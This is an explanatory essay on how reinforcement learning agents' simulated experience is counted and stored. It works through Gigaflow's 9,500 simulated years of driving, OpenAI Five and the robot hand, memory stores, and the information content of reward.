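# What a reinforcement learning agent knows after thousands of simulated years

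## What is counted when an agent is said to have years of experience

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated street. A numerical score, the reward, measures how well the agent does, and training makes actions that led to more reward more likely. Most of this practice happens in simulators, because an untrained agent fails constantly and a computer can run thousands of simulated scenes at once.

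Developers often report how much an agent has practiced as an amount of time. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a driving agent trained on 9,500 years of simulated driving in under ten days. How closely this agent resembles a very old and very experienced driver depends first on what was added up to reach 9,500 years.

An observation is the data the agent receives at each step, which may leave out much of the environment's true state. The policy is the function that turns what the agent has observed into its next action. It is usually a neural network, defined by numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, which can change whether a car takes a bend or steers into the kerb. People usually freeze the weights at deployment, when they put the finished policy to use. An episode is one stretch of interaction, such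 as a game or a drive, after which the environment resets.

A training run alternates between two jobs. First, many copies of the policy, each controlling one body in one environment, act for a while, and the system records what they observed, what they did and what reward followed. The training procedure then uses the pooled records to adjust the single set of weights that all the copies share. *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* (2025) gives the basic rule for the adjustment:

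$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, M for the number of recorded steps, α for a small step size, and π(a | o) for the probability that the policy gives to action a on observation o. The advantage Aᵢ estimates how much better the action at recorded step i turned out than the policy's usual result from that point. A positive advantage makes the action more likely on similar observations, a negative one makes it less likely, and one close to zero changes almost nothing. Apple's Gigaflow and the OpenAI systems discussed below use Proximal Policy Optimization, a refinement of this rule that limits how far one update can move the policy.

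The total includes the steps taken by every copy of the agent, regardless of which copy took them. A thousand copies acting for one minute each therefore add as many steps as one copy acting for a thousand minutes, although all of their steps come from the first minute of acting.

Self-play multiplies the supply of experience. The opponents, or the other drivers, run on current or past versions of the policy being trained. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that the surrounding traffic then becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the task gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios. Training one policy for all vehicles also saves computing time and memory, according to *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026).

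### The arithmetic of 9,500 years

Gigaflow runs on one machine with eight graphics processors. It simulates 38,400 worlds in parallel, each a street map with between one and 150 road users, for a total of up to 5.76 million road users at once. Each road user has a destination, and its reward goes up when it arrives and down when it collides, leaves the road, runs a red light or drives roughly. One policy controls all the road users, from pedestrian-sized bodies to large vehicles, and receives each one's size and driving style as extra inputs.

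One step, or state transition, covers 0.3 seconds of simulated time for one road user. The system produces 4.4 billion transitions an hour, which is 1.32 billion seconds, or 42 years, of simulated time. A full run uses over a trillion transitions, which comes to 300 billion seconds, or about 9,500 years. At that rate, the run takes nine and a half days. These are years of continuous driving, and a person who drives an hour a day would need 24 calendar years to accumulate one of them.

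If each world has an average of 75 road users, the middle of the range, there are about 2.9 million of them at any time, and each one's share of the 9,500 years is about 29 hours. The run lasts about 227 hours, so each road user is simulated at roughly an eighth of real-time speed. The "360 000 times faster than real time" that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report is the combined rate for all of them.

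Those 29 hours are split into episodes of at most 1,200 steps, or six minutes. After each episode, the simulator places a new road user with a new size, destination and driving style. A trillion steps make more than 800 million episodes. The paper describes them as 9,500 years of "subjective" driving experience, but no single drive in the simulator lasted longer than six minutes.

The total measures how much the run sampled. The sample is geographically narrow. The run covers 1.6 billion kilometres on eight base maps with 136 kilometres of road between them, which the team stretched, sheared and flipped into 128 variants. On average, the fleet passed over each kilometre of the base maps almost twelve million times. The variety comes from the traffic, body lengths between 0.8 and 7 metres, drivers who care more or less about red lights, random signal timings, and the fifth of episodes in which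 the traffic lights are off. This deliberate variation of the simulator is known as domain randomisation. Simulating one car on one straight road for 9,500 years would have given the same total but a much poorer sample.

The 9,500-year figure also overstates how much experience the agent learns from. Late in training, most driving is routine, with advantages near zero, and the team drops such steps before each update. This removes about 80% of the data on average, leaving about 1,900 years for the policy to learn from. The filtering did not hurt the policy, and a smaller comparison run without it levelled off at substantially lower performance on one driving benchmark.

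An agent also learns far less from a simulated year than a person learns from a year of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested saved versions of the policy on a highway where an obstruction forces several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million transitions, about one year of pooled driving, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After about ten years, they drove forward without colliding and sometimes changed lanes. The cars did not all get through reliably until 100 billion transitions, or about 950 years.

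### Four things that "the agent" can mean

The word "agent" refers to at least four things, and it means different ones in "The agent drove for 9,500 years" and "the agent braked too late."

| What "the agent" refers to | In Gigaflow | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | The whole process that gathers experience from all copies and updates one set of weights | About 9,500 years |
| The weights | Some three million numbers that define the policy | None of their own; updates draw on about 1,900 years of steps |
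| One copy | One place in the simulator, filled by a succession of road users | About 29 hours on average |
| One copy in one episode | One road user, from its placement on the map to the reset | Six minutes at most |

The boundaries are firmer in some systems than in others. A robot on a laboratory bench keeps the same body from one episode to the next, so it makes sense to follow that copy over a week. In Gigaflow, almost the only thing connecting a road user with its successor is the shared weights, and even those change during a drive. The system collects 128 steps from each road user, about 38 simulated seconds, between rounds of updates, so a car that drives for the full six minutes uses about ten successive versions of the policy.

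A thought experiment helps to distinguish the four. A thousand people each live through one day in a town, and a teacher trains a single student on the results. The project has collected two years and nine months of experience in total, but each person has lived only one day of it. The student lived none of those days, and the time spent on lessons is counted separately.

An agent trained on a thousand parallel simulations, each lasting one simulated day, has about two years and nine months of experience in total. It could learn a great deal about anything that can happen within a day, since simulations that start in different states may reach situations that a single continuous run might not reach in years. But none of them lasts long enough to show how an action on Monday affects what happens on Friday. Variety is not guaranteed either. If all thousand simulations stay in the same situation,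 the total is still two years and nine months, but the agent learns about only that situation.

The story needs some changes to match reinforcement learning. The thousand people are copies of the student and behave as the student would at that stage of training. The teacher only strengthens or weakens the student's inclinations, without telling the student what happened to the copies, and then sends out a thousand new ones. In self-play, the strangers they meet in town are copies too. These changes make it harder to say that the experience belonged to somebody else, because everyone who had it was acting from the student's own dispositions. Even so, no one had more than a day of it.

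### How OpenAI counted

Other developers have published similar totals, but they did not all count the same thing. OpenAI Five was a system for Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, fight each other. OpenAI (2018) put its practice at 180 years of games a day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) multiplied that by the five heroes on a team to get 900 years. Counting both teams would give 1,800. Each figure is correct for what it counts. OpenAI counted the duration of each game once, regardless of the number of heroes, whereas the Gigaflow team counts every road user's time separately. By OpenAI's method, Gigaflow's total would be roughly 125 years instead of 9,500.

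OpenAI (2019) reported that OpenAI Five had accumulated about 45,000 years of experience over ten months, at an average of 250 years a day, by the time it beat the world champions in April 2019. That average implies 180 days of training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives the same number of days and explains that restarts and reversals took up the rest of the ten months. Each game ran at about half normal speed, so here too the years came from running many games in parallel.

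During those ten months the game's rules changed and the team altered the network more than twenty times, enlarging it from 43 million weights to 158 million. Afterwards Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game and the network. Its training used about a fifth of the computing resources, and it won over 98% of its games against the first agent. The first agent had spent part of its 45,000 years on earlier versions of the rules and network, so the total is a poor guide to skill.

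OpenAI's robot hand is the clearest evidence that such totals reflect the range of conditions in which a skill has to work. The hand had to turn a block to a given orientation. According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), learning this in one fixed simulation takes about three years of simulated experience. Reaching similar performance in a simulation that varies physical properties such as friction takes about a hundred years, which the system gathered in 50 hours. The roughly 97 additional years went toward making the same skill work across many slightly different simulated worlds.

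*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) reports roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, accumulated over several months, for the later hand that handled a Rubik's cube. When the researchers changed the network design during that time, they trained a new network to imitate the old one and continued from there. The 13,000 years are therefore a total across successive networks. The last network practised for only part of that time and acquired the earlier networks' skills by imitation.

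### Two tempting inferences

The Register called 900 years a day "far, far longer than any human lifetime". That is correct as arithmetic, and it is a short way from there to the thought that such an agent knows its world as a being of that age would. Spelled out, the inference needs four premises:

1. One agent had the experience.
2. That agent retained it.
3. It can use what it retained at deployment.
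4. The simulated world resembles the real one in the respects that matter.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "agent" means. It is true if the agent is the training run and false if it is any single copy. If the agent is the weights, the answer depends on whether being corrected by an experience counts as having it. The second and third premises concern what happens to past experience after an update and whether the deployed policy can access any of it. The policy normally can't access the training system's records, for example.

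There is already some reason for care about the fourth premise. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) explains that simulators like Gigaflow represent the world as ready-made objects, such as vehicles and lanes, because photorealistic simulation is too slow for training at this scale. That project adopts Gigaflow's broad approach but trains on the map of a real city, Tartu, to bring training closer to where its researchers hope to deploy the policy. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues withhold claims about physical roads until someone has transferred such a policy from simulation to reality. Each of the four premises can also be partly true, in which case the agent might know only some of what a very old driver knows.

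The opposite inference starts from the reset. When an episode ends, the system usually also erases the agent's working memory, the information that a copy carries from step to step without any change to its weights. So the agent remembers nothing from earlier episodes. By this reasoning, an agent knows only what it remembers, so even after thousands of simulated years it knows only the little it has seen in the last few minutes.

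Gigaflow's policy is a hard case for this argument. It has no working memory, even within an episode, and computes each action from the current observation alone. By this reasoning it should know very little about driving, yet it outscored specialist systems on three driving benchmarks. A defender of the argument can reply that driving well is different from knowing about driving. The argument's weak point is its second step, from not remembering to not knowing. People can ride bicycles long after they have forgotten learning to, and most of us would say that they know how. Whether a set of weights holds knowledge in that sense, or in a stronger one, depends on what training leaves in it.

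## The places where an agent's past can be kept

An agent's past can be kept in its weights, a recurrent state, a context window, a replay buffer or an external memory. One of these may hold an enormous record while another holds nothing, so it matters what writes to each store, when its contents disappear, and whether a copy of the agent can read it while acting.

Every copy uses the same weights to compute its actions, but they contain no list of events that it could search.

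A recurrent state is a set of numbers that the network produces at one step and receives as input at the next. In *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids*, Morad, Lu and colleagues (2024) treat it as a running summary of the episode so far. To train faster, they join many episodes into one long sequence, and they had to add an explicit reset at each boundary to stop information from leaking from one episode into the next.

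A context window is the stretch of recent input that the network receives in full at every step. It has a maximum length, whereas a recurrent state compresses a past of any length into a fixed number of values.

A replay buffer holds past transitions: what the agent observed, what it did, what reward followed and what it observed next. The training system samples from it to update the weights.

An external memory is a store outside the network that a copy of the agent can consult while it acts. It may hold records of earlier episodes, including other agents' episodes, or notes the agent has written.

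In the notation of the earlier update rule, the policies differ in what stands to the right of the bar:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{no working memory:} \quad & a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t) \\
\text{recurrent state } h\text{:} \quad & a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t), \quad h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t) \\
\text{context window of } k \text{ steps:} \quad & a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_{t-k+1}, \dots, o_t) \\
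\text{notes } m\text{:} \quad & (a_t, w_t) \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid o_t, m_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the last line, w is a second action, which changes the notes. The weights θ appear in every line. The replay buffer affects only the values that θ takes during training, so it doesn't appear in any line.

| Store | What writes to it | When its contents go | Can a deployed copy read it? | Do copies share it? |
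|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The training procedure | Later updates overwrite them; usually frozen at deployment | It runs on them but cannot look up an event | Yes |
| Recurrent state | The network, at every step | Usually at the end of the episode | Yes | No |
| Context window | New observations and the agent's own output | At the end of the episode or session, or when newer input pushes them out | Yes | No |
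| Replay buffer | The training system | The oldest records go when the buffer is full | Normally not | All copies may add to it; only the training system reads it |
| Retrieved records | The training system, other agents or people | When somebody deletes or replaces them | Yes, by a query | They can |
| The agent's own notes | The agent, through its actions | At the end of the episode in some designs, only on deletion in others | Yes | Only if the copies have access to the same notes |

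### How a game of Dota 2 passes through OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five used several of these stores at once. Berner and colleagues describe a cycle with four stages:

1. Worker machines run games in which the current policy plays against itself 80% of the time and against older versions 20% of the time.
2. The workers do not wait for a game to finish. After every 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play, they send the record to experience buffers on the optimisers, the graphics processors that compute updates.
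3. Each optimiser draws random samples of 16 consecutive steps from its buffer and works out how the weights should change. The system averages the results from up to 1,536 optimisers and applies them to a single set of about 158.5 million weights.
4. After 32 such updates, the system publishes a new version of the weights, and the workers' games continue with it.

A record of play is useful for only a short time. The team aimed to use each step about once on average. In experiments on early training, using the same data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the system from learning a competent policy. Data about eight versions old, a matter of minutes, also slowed learning significantly. In an early design, the workers sent only complete games, which could be hours old on arrival, and the updates computed from them were often "useless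 or destructive". A game from last week affects such training only through the changes it made to the weights. The system does keep old versions of the weights to use as opponents.

During a match, five replicas of the network, with identical weights, control the five heroes on a team. Teammates share their view of the map, so the replicas receive nearly the same observations, about 16,000 values per step. The differences are small, such as each unit's distance from the replica's own hero and an extra input that identifies the hero. But each replica has its own recurrent state of 4,096 units, which no other replica reads. From this state the researchers could predict, for example, whether a hero would soon help destroy a particular building.

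The network's observations include some of the past. They give the health of every unit on the map over the last 16 steps and the time since each hero was last in sight. The software around the network stores this history, so the recurrent state does not have to.

### Carrying the weights through more than twenty operations

The team used a method they called surgery to keep the skill already in the weights while the game and the network changed. They built a new network that started out behaving like the old one, then resumed training.

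Widening a layer is the simplest case. Suppose that part of the network turns an input x into y = W₁x + B₁, and the next layer turns that into z = W₂y + B₂. To add units to the middle layer, the team set

$$
\hat W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} W_1 \\ R \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
\hat B_1 = \begin{bmatrix} B_1 \\ R' \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
\hat W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} W_2 & 0 \end{bmatrix}
$$

where R and R′ are random numbers. The new units compute something arbitrary, but the next layer multiplies it by zero, so z stays exactly the same. Further training moves the zeros wherever the new units turn out to help. New observations came in the same way, with zeros on the weights that read them.

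Other changes could preserve the agent's behaviour only approximately. When the team doubled the recurrent state from 2,048 units to 4,096, giving the new weights ordinary random values would have disturbed the old units at the next step, but setting them to zero would have left the new units identical, and no update could have made them differ. The team used small random values, choosing the largest that caused no noticeable loss of skill. It usually could not remove an input without changing the behaviour, so it kept obsolete observations as inputs and fixed them at constant values.

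The team had to add new actions more slowly. A script had originally decided when a hero should use "buyback", which returns a dead hero to the game for a price. When the team handed this decision to the network all at once, the network decided worse than the script had, and the agent began to adapt its whole strategy to games in which everyone misused buyback. After that, the team phased in such changes, raising the share of games that used them from 0% to 100%. The team also had to apply each operation to the stored opponents, which would otherwise have played worse from then on.

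Surgery let the team move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the match against the world champions. Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after each of the twenty major surgeries would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40. The agent levelled off at a lower skill than one they later trained from scratch, possibly because habits suited to old versions of the game were hard to unlearn. Even so, the original agent kept its skill through several rule changes and an almost fourfold growth of its network.

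### A driver that cannot recall the previous second

Gigaflow's policy stores information only in its weights. During training, it receives information about the twenty nearest road users. A cyclist who drops off that list doesn't affect the next decision unless other inputs still reflect the cyclist's presence.

The agent can still carry out a manoeuvre that takes many steps, such as a three-point turn, because its current observation reflects much of the relevant past. The simulator keeps track of the route, and the observation includes the distance to the next waypoint, the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle, and its angle to the lane. A car halfway through a three-point turn is standing across the road, which is usually enough to determine what it should do next.

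The lack of memory even helped with traffic lights. No red light in training lasted longer than ten seconds. The team kept them short because an agent that values early rewards more than late ones might learn to run a long red light. Some of the benchmarks have much longer red lights, and the policy still waits at them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute this to the policy being reactive. It has no clock, so if nothing else on the road changes, its input is the same at the sixtieth second of a red light as at the fifth.

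Self-play does not require this design. *CounterPlay* (2026) also starts from a driving policy trained by self-play, but its policy acts on the history of its observations. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* lists partial observability, where the current observation does not determine the true state of the environment, among the main obstacles to putting a self-play driving policy into real traffic. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1994 result that, under partial observability, the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best one that uses its history.

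Toro Icarte and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid containing a cookie and a button. A hidden force pulls the agent down, so nine out of ten attempts to move up fail. Pressing the button switches the force off, and pressing it again switches it back on. The best plan is to press the button once and then fetch the cookie, but a reactive policy has no record of whether the button has already been pressed.

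In principle, one bit of external memory lets an agent act on something that happened many steps ago, even if its policy responds only to the current observation. The agent gets two extra actions, write 0 and write 1, and the bit becomes part of what it observes.

In practice, two standard learning methods failed to use the bit consistently, partly because the agent can write anything to it. If the agent records that the force is off before it has touched the button, its estimate of future reward jumps for no good reason, and learning becomes unstable. A more restricted memory worked much better. The agent could only choose whether to save its current observation, so it could not record something it had never observed.

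In the formal definition, an external memory has a set of possible contents, a set of writing actions, a rule for how the contents change, and a distribution of initial contents. Because the memory is reset from this distribution at the start of every episode, it is as short-lived as a recurrent state, even though it is outside the network.

### Whether replay is a kind of episodic memory

Replay buffers look more like human memory than weights do, because they hold records of particular events. The best-known system that uses one is DQN, from DeepMind, which learned to play Atari video games in 2015. Each record holds a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. A state consists of four successive screens, each a grid of 84 by 84 grey values, and the actions taken between them. DQN trains on records drawn at random from the buffer and can use each one several times.

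In *Experience Replay Algorithms and the Function of Episodic Memory*, the philosopher Alexandria Boyle asks whether DQN's records resemble episodic memory, the memory of events one has lived through, such as this morning's breakfast. Semantic memory holds general facts. Since plausibly no current AI system is conscious, she sets aside the feeling of reliving an event and compares the representations. An episodic memory typically combines the layout of a scene, the order in which things happened and the person's own part in them into a single representation whose structure mirrors the event. DQN's records have a similar structure. The grid mirrors the screen, the sequence mirrors the passage of time, and the actions and reward record what the agent did and how it went.

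Boyle concludes that DQN can serve as an idealised model of episodic memory. Researchers can switch off its replay and leave everything else intact, which they cannot do with a brain. Without replay, DQN's performance drops significantly, sometimes by a factor of ten. Boyle takes this as some evidence that episodic memory helps people build general knowledge, contrary to the currently dominant view that it exists mainly for imagining future and hypothetical situations.

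An obvious objection is that DQN uses its stored records only for training. When it chooses a move, its network receives the last four screens and nothing from the buffer. Boyle grants the point, noting that people often retrieve memories to decide what to do. She answers that a model need not match its target in every respect, and that DQN suits the question of how memories of events turn into general knowledge. For questions about decisions, she recommends the Episodic Controller, which looks up the actions that earned the most reward in similar past situations.

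That answer is good enough for Boyle's purpose, but the objection still applies to what a deployed agent remembers. "The agent" can mean the DQN training run, which stores past events and uses them, or a deployed copy, which has no access to any of them. Boyle likens DQN's training to the gradual conversion of episodic into semantic memory in people, but this doesn't resolve the objection, because a person can often still recall the episode afterwards.

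She also warns against extending her conclusions to other architectures without further argument, and Gigaflow is an example of why that caution is needed. To save space, its buffer stores the state of the whole simulated world, not any driver's view of it, and the training system later computes what each car would have observed. The team also describes its filter for routine steps as a variant of replay that samples most transitions "exactly zero times".

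Engineers can also give the acting policy access to the records. In *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022) note that an ordinary agent's past experiences play no direct role in its behaviour once learning is over. Their agent searches a dataset of past episodes as it acts. It compares its present situation with summaries of what led up to each moment in the dataset, then retrieves summaries of what followed the best matches.

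On Atari games, the dataset held the agent's own earlier play, and the agent learned faster and scored higher than the same system without retrieval. In other tests, the records came from different agents, and sometimes from different tasks. The retrieval process also has a small working memory that resets each episode, while the dataset is kept between episodes.

### Notes, summaries and files in language-model agents

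A language model is a network trained to continue text. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly runs such a model, carries out the action it writes and shows it the result. The model's weights usually stay fixed while the agent works, and the context window serves as working memory. Context windows have grown from about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in early GPT models to 200,000 or more, according to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026).

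A long enough task will fill any window. *Memory in the Loop* (2026) reports experiments that varied the size of the window and the distance between where a fact appeared and where the agent needed it. In three families of tasks, the agent failed exactly when that distance exceeded the window. The decline was abrupt because the model cannot access a fact outside the window.

Developers have several ways around this. A program can replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, but *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) notes that the details left out cannot be recovered. MemGPT, also discussed in that paper, moves text between the window and outside storage, much as a computer moves data between working memory and disk. Other agents keep files of notes. In A-Mem, described in *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the model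 organises linked notes and revises them over time.

A reset that clears the window at the end of a session leaves files intact, and they last until somebody deletes them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* argues that longer windows do not make outside storage unnecessary, because a window of any length provides neither storage between sessions nor control over deletion and access. People can also read and correct files more easily than weights. But a false note lasts as long as its file, whereas the false bit in the cookie problem disappeared at the end of the episode.

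With these additions, two copies with the same weights but different files can behave as if they had different histories, and two copies with access to the same file can each use what the other has written. Sharing a file is like giving the student in the earlier thought experiment about a thousand people in a town all thousand diaries. The student would not have lived those days but could look up what happened on any of them.

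Copies of an agent can also have different weights. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes adapters, which are small sets of added weights that store new information while the model's original weights stay unchanged. A developer could give each user's copy a different adapter. Training can also move information from an agent's records into its weights. *Learning to Remember* (2026) includes reinforcement learning among the uses of an agent's stored experiences.

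A file affects behaviour only when its contents reach the context window. Some agents fetch notes only once, at the start of a turn, so they can't use a note they didn't fetch if it becomes relevant several steps later. *Memory in the Loop* proposes a store that the agent can read and write at every step.

### Wiping one store at a time

We can test which store a behaviour depends on by erasing one store, leaving the others intact, and seeing what the agent can no longer do. In the cookie problem, erasing the bit after the agent has pressed the button makes the agent go back and press it again, which turns the force back on. Deleting DQN's replay buffer during training harms further learning, but deleting it after training doesn't affect how the finished network plays. Clearing a language-model agent's context window disrupts the current task at once, while deleting a file may make no difference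 until the agent next needs it.

Two places may hold the same information about an agent's past, so wiping either one alone can appear harmless. For example, if OpenAI Five lost its recurrent state in the middle of a game, it would still receive the time since each enemy hero was last in sight.

An empty recurrent state can also mislead the network, because in training that state normally occurs only at the start of an episode. Morad and colleagues mention earlier work in which agents did better when training segments taken from the middle of an episode began with a realistic state instead of zeros. An agent that fails after its state is erased may have lost information it needed, or it may be acting as though the episode had just begun. Substituting a state from the same point in a different episode helps distinguish these two causes.

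Gigaflow's deployed driver has no working memory, so whatever it has kept from 9,500 simulated years is in its three million weights. Replacing those weights with random numbers would leave the car unable to stay in its lane.

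## How much of the experience the weights retain

The training system computes each update to the weights from records of what copies of the agent observed, what they did and the rewards they received. It soon discards those records, and only the change in the weights remains. How much of the 9,500 years of experience the agent can retain depends on how much information the records supply and how much the weights can hold.

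### What one transition does to the weights

For a single recorded step, the policy-gradient update is

$$
\Delta\theta = \alpha \, A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t), \qquad A_t \approx r_t + \gamma V(o_{t+1}) - V(o_t)
$$

This is the earlier update rule applied to one step, where Δθ is the change in the weights. The gradient is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and the advantage A determines how far the weights move.

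The training system estimates the advantage using a second learned function, V, called the value function or critic, which predicts how much reward will follow an observation. The advantage is the reward r at this step, plus the predicted reward from the next observation, minus the predicted reward from the current one. The factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) combines such estimates over several steps.

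Suppose a car approaches a junction and its policy assigns a 50% probability to braking and 50% to continuing. The car brakes, and the advantage is 2. If the policy had just one adjustable score per action and a step size of 0.1, the update would raise the score for braking by 0.1 and lower the score for continuing by 0.1, making the probability of braking about 55%. The new scores contain no picture of the junction and aren't enough to work out what happened there. If the car had braked twice, with advantages of 3 and −1, the combined update would be the same as for two advantages of 1, although only the first pair includes a result worse than expected.

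A real network uses the same weights everywhere instead of keeping a separate score for each junction, so an update after one drive also changes what the car does in other places where the network receives similar inputs. Gigaflow combines 256,000 transitions in each update, and many different sets of drives would have produced the same update.

PPO also limits the influence of any one event. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* gives the quantity that it maximises for each step:

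$$
\begin{cases} A_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0 \\ A_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid o_t)}
$$

The ratio ρ is the action's current probability divided by its probability when the copy took it. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, an action that started at 10% gets no further credit for rising above 12% in that round of updates, even if it led to the best result the agent has ever had. To become much more likely than that, the action has to keep turning out well in later rounds.

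### At most one bit per win or loss

In 2025 several writers argued that reward contains very little information in the first place. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent receives reward only for winning, each game delivers at most one bit, however long it lasts. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the amount for an agent that succeeds with probability p:

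$$
H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)
$$

A win-or-loss result gives an agent an average of one bit of information at a success rate of 50%, about 0.81 bits at 25% and 0.54 at 12.5%. An agent that wins 1% of its games gets only 0.08 bits per game, because it nearly always gets the result it expected. Self-play helps because evenly matched sides each win about half the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) applies this reasoning to language models. A model learning to predict text gets up to 16 bits of information from each token early in training and perhaps 3 bits later. If it instead learns only whether its final answer was right, it gets at most one bit from a 10,000-token chain of reasoning, or 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the gap in information per token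 grows to a factor of about a million.

Ord calls this a ceiling. A learner may extract less than the reward contains, and some bits are worth far more than others. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) shows that learning can fall far below the ceiling. It studies problems in which only a few of many inputs matter, and proves that a policy gradient computed from the final reward alone can contain negligible information about which inputs those are.

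If reinforcement learning supplies so few bits, a small number of weights should be able to store what it teaches. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tested this prediction by training only adapters, the small sets of added weights described earlier. In one run, a language model with 8 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter, with 3 million weights, matched the results of training the whole model.

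In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to raise a 7-billion-weight model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised the score only to 83%. The gain is smaller in another set of results in the paper, from training on harder problems, where the untrained model scored 88.2% on the school problems and the version with 13 trained numbers scored 91.8%.

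In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model by reinforcement learning, then compressed what it had learned. They taught a second model to reproduce its behaviour with very few trainable numbers and rounded those numbers. The second model's changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible than the first's and preserved 84–97% of the first model's performance. Some similar evidence comes from outside language models. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a control policy with 675,609 weights could learn new tasks competitively through adapters 1–5% of that size.

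All four experiments started from a network that already had most of the skills it needed. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a speculative blog post, argues that a few relevant bits can redirect a network that already understands language. It accepts the estimate of roughly one bit per attempt but notes that the whole bit concerns success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any particular task. An agent that starts from random weights has to learn everything from its reward, including how to perceive its surroundings. The post gives this as the reason early agents needed millions of hours to learn Atari games that people pick up in minutes.

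The 13-number result doesn't suggest that driving fits into 26 bytes, because Gigaflow, OpenAI Five and the Tartu driving policies all started from random weights. At one bit for each of its 800 million episodes, Gigaflow would have received up to 100 megabytes, while its policy's three million weights take up 12 megabytes at 32 bits each. For an agent with thousands of simulated years of experience, storage can be a tighter limit than the supply of information, even if each episode yields only one bit.

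### What the agent learns from besides the final result

Most simulated agents receive more than one bit per episode. The Tartu policies get a reward for each waypoint, penalties for collisions, red lights and harsh acceleration, and small rewards every tenth of a second for keeping to the lane and moving forward. A 30-second episode contains 300 of these tenth-of-a-second steps.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared graded rewards with pass/fail rewards on the task of drawing a box around an object in a photograph. Some runs were rewarded according to how much their box overlapped the correct one, and others only for whether the overlap passed a threshold. All the runs did about equally well when a 50% overlap counted as correct, but the threshold runs fell behind when judged by stricter standards than the one they had trained on. Giving them more attempts per image didn't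 help, because a barely acceptable box earned the same reward as a nearly perfect one.

Counting the individual rewards in a dense signal overstates how much the agent can learn from them. A car in the middle of an empty lane receives almost the same reward three hundred times in a row, and once the critic has learned to predict that reward, it learns almost nothing from seeing it again.

The critic is another source of detail. Once it has learned that approaching a stationary lorry at high speed usually leads to a crash, speeding up behind one gets a negative advantage several seconds before any crash. The agent can then learn which of its actions was the mistake. The critic learned its predictions from earlier rewards, so it can't add information about what earns reward. But it also learns from the order of observations, which contains information about how the world works.

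How much of that information ends up in the critic depends on what the agent trained to do. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single rewarded square. The best achievable value of any other square depends only on its distance from the goal. If two squares are equally far away, you can't tell from their values which one a given move leads to. A second goal may be closer to one square than to the other, and then their values differ.

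Letcher and colleagues prove that exact value estimates for a rich enough set of goals determine how the environment responds to every action. They also devised a method for extracting this world model from an agent. In a grid of four rooms, the method recovered the model almost perfectly from one goal when moves were reliable, four when wind disturbed them, and twenty when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, a continuous simulated task, they extracted a model from an agent that had trained on only four goals, all of them positions. They then trained a new policy entirely inside the extracted model. It was nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, although the original agent had never been given a speed as a goal.

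Gigaflow and the Tartu policies train on random destinations and randomly weighted rewards, so their critics also have to evaluate the same road for many different goals. These critics plausibly contain a good deal of information about how traffic moves, but Letcher and colleagues tested a different type of agent in much smaller worlds. A deployed car may also lack the critic. Gigaflow's critic is a separate network that the policy doesn't need for driving. In the Tartu network, the policy and critic share all but their final layers, so much of what the critic learned stays in the deployed policy.

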